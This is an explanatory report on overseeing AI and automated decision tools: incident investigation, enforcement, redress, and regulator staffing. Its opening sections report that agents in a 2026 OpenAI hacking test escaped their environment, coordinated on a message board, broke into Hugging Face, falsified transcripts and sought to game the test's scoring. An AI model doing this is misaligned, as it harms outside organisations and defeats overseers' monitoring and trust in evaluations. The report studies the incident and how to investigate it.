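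METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log every incident in which an agent misbehaves and to investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A complete log would at least give a count of incidents that does not depend on news coverage. To calculate a rate, a company would also have to record how many tasks its agents attempted.

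### The inquiry after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off. Agents, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, announced it on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

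OpenAI published its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. After an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the agents' messages. The tests then resumed, although the leaders of that response did not yet know what the messages meant. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests, and it estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It has since made clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test.

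On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR researchers and a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and investigated seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

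The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In its first account, in July, OpenAI (2026) described models that broke in to get the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. If so, keeping the answers somewhere safer might not have stopped them. OpenAI's August account, which drew partly on METR's work, includes both motives.

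The inquiry also showed that it matters who selects the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out this limitation, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, including some that METR already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random, traced them to their senders and estimated that the agents in its collection of transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who must rely on records a company has selected could use the same check.

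The investigation had other weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Most of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. Agents in the incident had also falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, though the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests of the technique. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

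The agreement also excluded the earlier warnings, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. In Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when". The public still has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of this.

### What the law required OpenAI to report

California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but not when it happens during an evaluation.

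The exclusion exists because developers run some tests to provoke bad behaviour, and having to report every time they succeed would discourage testing. But these agents had reached another company's servers, where the harm was no longer part of a test. Developers also tend to relax safeguards during such tests, so the exclusion leaves out some of the occasions when an escape is most likely. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53.

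It is less clear what the AI Act requires. A separate article makes developers of the most powerful general models report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk systems does not cover that article. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the break-in at all. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that it accounted for only roughly 5% of the activity. A break-in that injured nobody may also not count as a serious incident. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de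 détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, but a company may do that as a precaution.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office nonetheless sent formal requests to both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. Some of these questions cover matters that METR had agreed not to examine. By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies, and formal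 investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### How far the comparison with air accidents goes

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called for "NTSB-level access" in future inquiries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States.

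| | NTSB after a crash | METR after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Airline must notify it at once, and it needs no invitation | OpenAI invited it |
| Questions | Board decides | Seven, by agreement |
| Evidence | Can enter premises, test parts and subpoena records | Could request data and interviews |
| Preservation | Airline must protect the wreckage and recorders | OpenAI decided what to keep |
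| Publication | Board decides | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The NTSB brings in engineers from the airline and the manufacturer because they know the aircraft, but it keeps control of the inquiry and writes the conclusions. It looks for causes rather than legal blame, and American courts cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. It cannot order repairs, but the aviation regulator can require every airline with the same type of aircraft to make them.

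Most of this would have suited the Hugging Face inquiry, because the break-in had a date, a victim and detailed records, and investigators could reconstruct it step by step. The faulty welfare form is similar, since rescoring the claims shows who was affected.

The comparison works less well for harms that appear only across many cases. When ImpactPro underestimated the needs of Black patients, there was no single event to investigate, and no patient's file would have revealed the problem. Researchers found it when they compared Black and white patients with the same score and saw that the Black patients were sicker. This is closer to how epidemiologists trace the source of a disease, by comparing rates between groups, than to how engineers examine a wreck.

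An investigator of such harms would still need the NTSB's power to demand records and publish without permission. But it could not wait for someone to report an accident, so it would also need the power to request error counts from an office that has reported nothing and to check a random sample of the people the office's tool did not flag. It would have to be able to protect evidence before anyone suspects a fault, since the logs may be gone by the time a pattern becomes visible.

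## Enforcing the rules and giving redress

When a tool has wronged someone, an authority can act on what it finds in its own checks, or the person affected can complain, appeal or sue. In the office with the faulty form, the 40 claimants who complained got their cases cleared. The other 440 didn't know about the fault, but an authority with the error counts could order the office to put things right for all 480.

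### What each route needs

To enforce the rules, an authority needs the power to obtain records, staff who can interpret them, and a penalty large enough to matter. The person affected does not need to know about the tool. Redress through a complaint requires much more from that person, who must know that a tool was involved, suspect that it was wrong, and find the body that takes complaints. That body must then accept that the complaint falls within its remit.

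Few complaints get through all these steps. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, 10% of them learn that software scored them, 20% of those suspect the score and complain, and 25% of the complaints reach the responsible authority. The authority receives five complaints. It would receive 20 if every complaint reached it, and 50 if every rejected applicant knew about the tool but still only 25% of complaints reached it.

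People also need to be able to compare how they are treated with how others are treated. In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*, Sam Levine (2026), who heads New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, describes a 1902 boycott on the Lower East Side, where the price of kosher meat had jumped from 12 to 18 cents a pound. Levine argues that the women who organised it succeeded partly because everyone could see the same price, whereas a company that personalises prices "sees everyone while each of us sees only ourselves". A job applicant rejected by software similarly cannot see who else it rejected.

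Some US states are trying to fix the first step by requiring notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, but it has postponed the rules on how to do so. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, will require employers to disclose the tool's trade name and the sources of its data. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to state the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, so rejected applicants will not learn what counted against them.

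### New York City's two complaints

Under Local Law 144, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can look for violations itself, but it has mostly waited for complaints. People can use its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* to report employers that used a tool without an audit, a posted summary or the required notices. However, an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that there was a tool to report.

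The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in those two years. The auditors placed 12 test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and only three reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that operators often sent the other callers to the wrong agency and told one to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The helpline did not log most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so the department's records would not have shown the problem.

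The department had also reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, DLA Piper reports. One company could have several, so this doesn't mean that 17 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt list problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office, but had hardly used either.

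All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The sample therefore left out employers that ignored the law altogether, which are the ones a complaint system most needs to catch.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part. The table groups the main ones by its answer.

| What the auditors recommended | The department's answer |
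|---|---|
| Publish clear filing instructions and train staff across divisions | Agreed |
| Track each complaint from arrival to outcome | Agreed |
| Consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly | Agreed |
| Check that employers renew their audits every year | Agreed |
| Use interviews, demonstrations and system documents | Agreed |
| Find out why so few people complain | Declined |
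| Set up ways to find violations without a complaint | Declined |
| Fully investigate the potential violations in the audit | Declined, though it might review some |

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. The argument about resources has some force. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The argument about non-compliance is weak, because the department declined the recommendations that would have produced such evidence.

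Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has led the department since early 2026, and the new mayor has given it more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The department now looks for violations in other areas without waiting for complaints. The National Law Review reports that in February the department wrote to more than 56,000 employers about paid time off, using its own study to judge who was likely to be breaking the law. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the research division helped recover $131.5 million for DoorDash delivery workers. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy of enforcing existing laws against AI companies, and WilmerHale advises businesses to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts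 them. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The department can check a delivery company's wages by comparing its payment records for every worker with the legal minimum. Hiring software is harder to police this way because Local Law 144 doesn't give the department comparable records. The department could still start with the 17 potential violations that state auditors have already found.

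### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013 it introduced a model that learned from past cases and scored applications by their risk of being wrong. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". An official reviewed each high-scoring application but did not learn why it had scored highly.

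People, not the model, decided how harshly to treat parents with errors in their paperwork. Officials read the law as requiring parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs to repay the whole year's allowance, so a parent who could not account for a few hundred euros could owe tens of thousands. Officials also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In separate operations, investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used.

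Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, received a demand for more than €100,000 in 2012 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences. The tax authority did not yet have the model when it sent the demand, so the model can't have singled her out initially. An audit of the software alone would have missed a good part of the scandal.

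The accused parents had formal recourse, although Wang and colleagues wrote that they had none. They could object to the tax authority and then go to the administrative courts. But the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, so a parent could use every right of appeal and still lose. The court abandoned that reading only in October 2019.

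In 2014, the lawyer Eva González Pérez began challenging the stopped payments on behalf of parents at one childminding agency. In 2017, the National Ombudsman recommended compensating those parents, and a lawyer inside the tax authority gave similar advice. The authority did not have to follow either recommendation and ignored both. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents until the scale of the problem became clear. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

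The data-protection authority had the clearest legal power over the model. In July 2020 it found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. By then the tax authority had stopped using the model.

A second Dutch case suggests that the lesson spread slowly. The agency that pays student grants used a risk score to decide whom to check for falsely claiming to live away from home, and it disproportionately checked students with a migration background. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) found that there had been no proactive oversight and that no court had investigated the discrimination. Judges had heard individual students' appeals, but a single student's file shows whether that student lived at home and little about who else was visited. Journalists exposed the pattern in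 2023, and the government later set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students. NL Times reported that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a fixed calculation, not a learned model. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

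Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, during which they claim a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The person has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging their income over the year makes it look as though they earned A$1,000 every fortnight and should have received A$50 instead of A$500. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of A$5,850.

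Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, often by asking employers for payslips. The scheme left that work to recipients, who had to find payslips from years earlier or accept the estimate. Many never saw the letter or no longer had the records.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. From 2017, members of a tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a court, but the agency did not appeal and kept sending debts to everyone else. In April 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness but did not settle whether it was legal. When Madeleine Masterton brought a test case in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the reason for a hearing. In November 2019 the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal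 Court declared her debt unlawful.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Learned model that chose claims for review | Formula that estimated past income |
| Human decisions | Reclaiming a year's allowance over small gaps | Dropping staff checks and treating an estimate as a debt |
| Early warnings | Parents' lawyer in 2014, ombudsman in 2017 | Government lawyers in 2014, tribunal in 2017 |
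| What forced the change | Press and parliament, from 2019 | Test case in the Federal Court, 2019 |
| Repayment | Case by case, unfinished in 2025 | Largely automatic, from 2020 |

The Australian government could refund people quickly because it knew which debts were based on averaging, and it announced A$721 million in repayments in 2020. The Dutch had to reconstruct thousands of separate decisions and the losses that followed, such as evictions and broken marriages. Refunds don't cover such losses, and in 2025 Australia agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

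People in both countries had a right of appeal, but it did little for those who didn't use it. An agency that loses an appeal on a point affecting other people should have to either take it to a higher court or apply the ruling to all of them. In Australia, this rule would have forced a decision on Robodebt in 2017.

### Explanations and human review

A person who knows why a tool flagged them can sometimes correct the mistake at once. Most of the 480 claimants with the faulty form needed only to be told that their moving date was missing.

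European data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind a solely automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but just handing over a formula is not. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data-protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

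The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of most high-risk systems, even if a person made the final decision. This right will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. In the United States, lenders have long had to give the main reasons for refusing credit, but no equivalent federal rule covers job applicants.

An explanation can show a 23-year-old claimant that frequent moves raised their score. It can't show that the tool wrongly flags 8% of honest young people and 3% of honest older people, because that comparison requires everyone's records.

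The value of a right to human review depends on what the reviewer can see and change. Dutch officials reviewed the model's selections without knowing the reasons for them, and then applied rules that were harsher than any score. The person who hears an appeal should not have made the first decision, and should be able to restore payment that day.

### Who has to prove what

Robodebt recipients had to disprove debts that the government had never established. Someone who sues over a hiring tool must instead bring evidence of discrimination, even though the employer and supplier hold the data.

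In a US disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that the employer's tool disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then justify the tool as related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to use. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends this law as one of the few existing means of accountability for automated hiring, because it focuses on whether a test measures what the job requires. The EEOC, which Burrows used to chair, has stopped pursuing such cases, so applicants now have to gather the initial evidence without its help.

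EU law is somewhat more favourable to claimants. In a 1989 Danish case about the company Danfoss, the Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A court could apply the same reasoning to an opaque hiring score, but someone would still need data showing that one group scores lower on average.

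A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and ease the burden of proof, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed job or a late benefit payment.

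### Contracts and who pays

A contract between a supplier and a customer can't remove a claimant's right to sue the customer, but it can determine who pays in the end. Suppose the welfare office pays its supplier £200,000 a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a court awards the 480 claimants £1,000 each, the office owes £480,000 and can recover at most £200,000, even if the supplier was entirely at fault. If the contract also makes the office responsible for checking every score, the office may recover nothing.

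The cap on the supplier's liability gives it too little reason to find faults. The office should at least insist that the cap exclude faults the supplier knew about and didn't disclose. It also needs a clause requiring the supplier to hand over records when someone sues. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to contract for help with audits and notice of changes. Those terms would also help rejected applicants.

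### In court

The group of older applicants suing the software company Workday could be very large, because Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. Under US age-discrimination law, people must opt in to such a group, so they have to know that an employer they applied to years ago used Workday.

In a lawsuit filed against Eightfold in January 2026, job applicants argue that the company's scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants should have been able to see their scores and dispute mistakes. Eightfold disputes the claims. If the argument succeeds, applicants could see their scores without first proving discrimination, which may help most of them more than a share of a settlement would.

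Filing deadlines can prevent people from suing when they don't know what happened to them. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that automatically accused claimants of fraud. A later review found that about 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong. The agency had seized claimants' tax refunds and wages. It argued that they had sued too late because the six-month deadline ran from the date of its notices, which many claimants never saw. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the state took the money. In 2024, nearly nine years after the case began, a judge approved a $20 million settlement.

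Organisations can sometimes sue without identifying anyone a system has harmed. In 2020, campaign groups and a trade union won a Dutch court case that stopped SyRI, a government system that combined databases to pick out people at risk of committing benefit fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI did not adequately protect privacy. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person, which would have been nearly impossible because the government kept the model secret.

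### A complaint with nowhere to go

In August 2026 Denmark, like many other member states, had not yet designated an authority to supervise high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. A Danish benefit claimant therefore had no office to send a complaint under the Act to.

Little is lost for now, while the duties for those systems have not yet taken effect. Danes can also take a privacy complaint to the data-protection authority or a discrimination complaint to the Board of Equal Treatment. Neither body is clearly suited to a complaint only that a tool is inaccurate. Denmark's benefits agency already uses models to look for fraud, and a new authority will need time to learn how they work. A government that is late could require its data-protection authority to receive complaints and keep them until the permanent body opens.

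### Complaints or inspections

Complaints cost an authority little, since it pays only to handle the cases it receives. They can also reveal things an inspector would not think to check, as the Uber drivers' complaint did. But more than 170 drivers brought that complaint with an organisation's support, and they all knew that the company used software to manage them.

Relying on complaints can also direct enforcement at the wrong people. A New York City audit of building inspections, quoted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), found that over-reliance on anonymous calls to 311 had contributed to unfairly high fines in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. With hiring tools, complaints may instead steer enforcement towards employers of professionals who know the law and have time to write. A warehouse applicant who gets no reply will probably apply elsewhere rather than complain.

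The main weakness of relying on complaints is that a low number is hard to interpret. Two complaints in two years could mean that nearly every employer complied or that hardly anyone knew how to object. Inspections can help show which is true. If 10% of employers covered by a law were breaking it, a thorough check of 50 chosen at random would find about five violators, and the chance of finding none would be only 0.5%. Fifty clean results would therefore be good evidence that violations were uncommon.

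Such checks need not take long. If an official spent three hours on each posting, rechecking all 32 companies' postings would take about two and a half weeks. Checking whether an employer with no posting uses a tool takes longer, because someone has to ask for contracts or watch a recruiter at work. The authority also needs a list of employers to draw from, which it would have if every large employer had to file an audit or an exemption statement.

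An authority with six inspectors might reasonably put two on complaints, two on random checks and two on the tools that can do the most harm. If the random checks keep finding violations that nobody complained about, it should move inspectors from complaints to random checks. For benefits and court tools, it should prioritize inspections over complaints from the start, since claimants who have lost an income are often the least able to pursue a complaint.

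## Staffing and funding the overseers

Random inspections, audits and investigations all require experts' time. When New York City's department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, outsiders could not easily judge that explanation. A budget or headcount alone doesn't show how many tools an authority can check.

### How to judge capacity

| Measure | What to ask | How the figure can mislead |
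|---|---|---|
| Technical posts | How many people who can test a model work there today? | Authorised posts may be empty |
| Budget | How much goes on checking tools, and until when? | A launch grant may have to last several years |
| Legal powers | Can the authority demand records and order a stop? | It may never have used them |
| Data and computing | Can it store case records safely and run its own tests? | Access may depend on the company's goodwill |
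| Completed checks | How many did it finish last year, and how many found a fault? | A quick look at a website counts the same as a full audit |
| Tools in its charge | How many are there, and how fast is the number growing? | The register may be incomplete |

The most useful single figure is the number of completed checks divided by the number of tools. The quality of the checks also needs testing, since the New York department's review of 32 companies found one problem where state auditors found at least 17. An outside body could repeat a few checks each year to see whether it gets the same results.

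### Empty posts at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in military AI through testing, assessment and monitoring. A GAO audit published in October 2026 found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of that February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

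According to GAO, the department had reported 378 AI uses by that month, or 126 for each person in the division. If every post were filled, there would be 38 per person. These ratios overstate the workload because the division mainly writes guidance, which the armed services and defence agencies are supposed to apply.

The guidance has suffered too. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The vacancies may not be the main cause, since officials said the council had not met because of other priorities.

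GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in three cases the respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common this is across the other 368.

The department agreed to address the division's staffing. It must first work out how many people it needs, but GAO (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who worked on AI or which posts required AI skills. Some of GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

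A reorganisation that began in May 2025 cut the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks weapons of all kinds, from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. The order for the cuts projected savings of $300 million a year. Civilian agencies have also lost staff, including 63 at the IRS who worked on AI.

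### Counting Europe's authorities

Published counts of the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act range from eight to about 2,000, because they count different things.

| Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 27 countries | March 2026 | Countries with a single point of contact on the Commission's list |
| 9 of 27 countries | June 2026 | Countries that have designated both a market surveillance and a notifying authority |
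| About 2,000 bodies | Undated | Apparently, mostly existing inspectors of products that might contain AI |

Marcelin counts eight single points of contact, the offices through which the European Commission and other countries reach a country's AI authorities. The Commission marks three of them, those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

The Future of Life Institute compiled its count of nine countries from national laws. The nine include Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which are not on the Commission's list. The institute classes Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain as only partly ready, though all three are on that list. The Commission's list is therefore a poor guide to which countries have acted.

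*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives the largest figure. The figure seems to be based on lists of bodies that already inspect 38 categories of goods, such as toys, lifts and fertilisers. CMS's examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. These bodies may one day have to examine a toy or a lift containing AI, but they won't check CV-ranking tools. The total averages about 74 bodies per country. Ireland designated about 15, and its government then announced that Ireland was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025).

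The June count is the relevant one for hiring, credit and welfare tools. Nine countries had appointed both authorities, and another 12 had appointed one of them or had a bill or an announcement. Ten months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither. Germany's bill still needed approval from both houses of parliament.

Sources disagree about Denmark, so even this count is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute lists the country as finished because a law designating three authorities took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor. Both could be right if the 2025 law covers only the parts of the Act that applied first, such as the bans.

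A designation is also weak evidence of an authority's capacity. Hungary designated a government minister, and Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner. The AI Act requires these authorities to have adequate money, people and equipment but sets no minimum.

### Testing models and checking tools

The best-known staffing figures concern people who test the most advanced general models. According to a Commission reply reported before August 2026 in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 in late July. Both counts are about 40, and they may differ because people left or because they treat temporary staff differently.

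Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people. About 40 more posts are expected in 2027, which would bring their total to about 111 if the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves.

Outsiders have asked for more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units. Both numbers are hard to test because nobody yet knows how many investigations the office will have to run at once. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the criticism had continued since enforcement began.

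The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests advanced models, began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute that year, so public bodies compete for specialists with each other as well as with companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is smaller, and Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024.

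Few of these people check deployed prediction tools. That work falls mostly to general regulators, whose budgets cover all their duties. The UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission had a budget of £17.1 million in 2024. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had $455 million in fiscal year 2024 and received 88,531 new discrimination charges of every kind. Neither budget figure shows how many staff can test a hiring score.

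In 2024, the UK government set aside a total of £10 million to help its regulators prepare for AI, a tenth of the AI Security Institute's initial funding. The institute needs expensive computing power, which explains part of the difference. But the regulators have many more tools to check, and those tools already affect people's jobs, loans and benefits.

National auditors are short of specialists too. GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes hiring experts in AI and data science faster, but its IT unit has lost many staff (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*).

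### How long 126 audits would take

Suppose an audit office has ten specialists, each working 200 days a year, and an audit takes one specialist 100 days. The office can complete 20 audits a year. The IRS's internal inventory held 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, so auditing a list of that length would take more than six years.

| Change to the assumptions | Audits a year | Years to audit 126 tools |
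|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6.3 |
| Only three of the ten posts are filled | 6 | 21 |
| Each specialist loses 60 days a year to complaints and court cases | 14 | 9 |
| Slow suppliers stretch each audit to 150 days | 13 | 9.5 |
| A shorter audit takes 50 days | 40 | 3.2 |

These figures hold only if the list stays the same length. Twenty audits a year can keep up with growth of up to 16%. If the list grew by 69% in a year, as the federal inventory did in 2025, the office would gain 87 tools while it audited 20.

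Audits also go out of date. To audit every tool once every three years, the office would need to complete 42 audits a year, which would take 21 specialists. The general formula is:

specialists = tools × days per audit ÷ (years between audits × working days per specialist)

Most tools don't need a full audit. An oversight office could spend a day on each one, reading its documents and asking what happens to the people it flags, and sort the tools by how much harm they could do.

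| Group | Tools | Days for each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial sorting | 126 | 1 | 126 |
| Can stop an income, a job or medical care | 26 | 100 | 2,600 |
| Can cause delay or extra checks | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Little effect on anyone | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Total | | | 3,646 |

Ten specialists would finish in about 1.8 years instead of 6.3. The bigger gain comes from sorting the tools first, which would cut the average wait for a tool in the most harmful group from just over three years, if the office audited in random order, to about nine months.

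The office will sort some tools wrongly, because a tool that looks harmless on paper may decide who gets paid. It could give full audits to five of the 60 low-risk tools, chosen at random, which would take another 500 days. If 12 of the 60 were misplaced, the audits would have a 69% chance of including at least one of them. If only three were misplaced, the chance would be 23%. Five random audits can therefore show that the sorting is badly wrong, but they will miss most isolated mistakes.

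An audit costs little compared with the money a large tool handles. At £120 an hour for a specialist, twice what the hypothetical welfare office pays for a caseworker's time, a 100-day audit with seven and a half hours of work a day costs £90,000. Spread over three years, that is £30,000 a year, or 2.5% of the £1.2 million that the office's fraud tool nets each year after the cost of checking claims.

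### Auditing in the Global South

Published independent audits of AI are rare outside the richer countries. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for published audits and assessments of AI in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, and only ten to fifteen on a strict definition. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms.

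The study comes from Eticas, an organisation that did many of the audits itself. One audit, finished in 2020, covered a Latin American government's tool that scores 3.9 million children by their risk of harm. The tool actually predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that this one was chosen because the model could predict it best, not because it came closest to the harm. A child the authorities never noticed may be in great danger and still get a low score.

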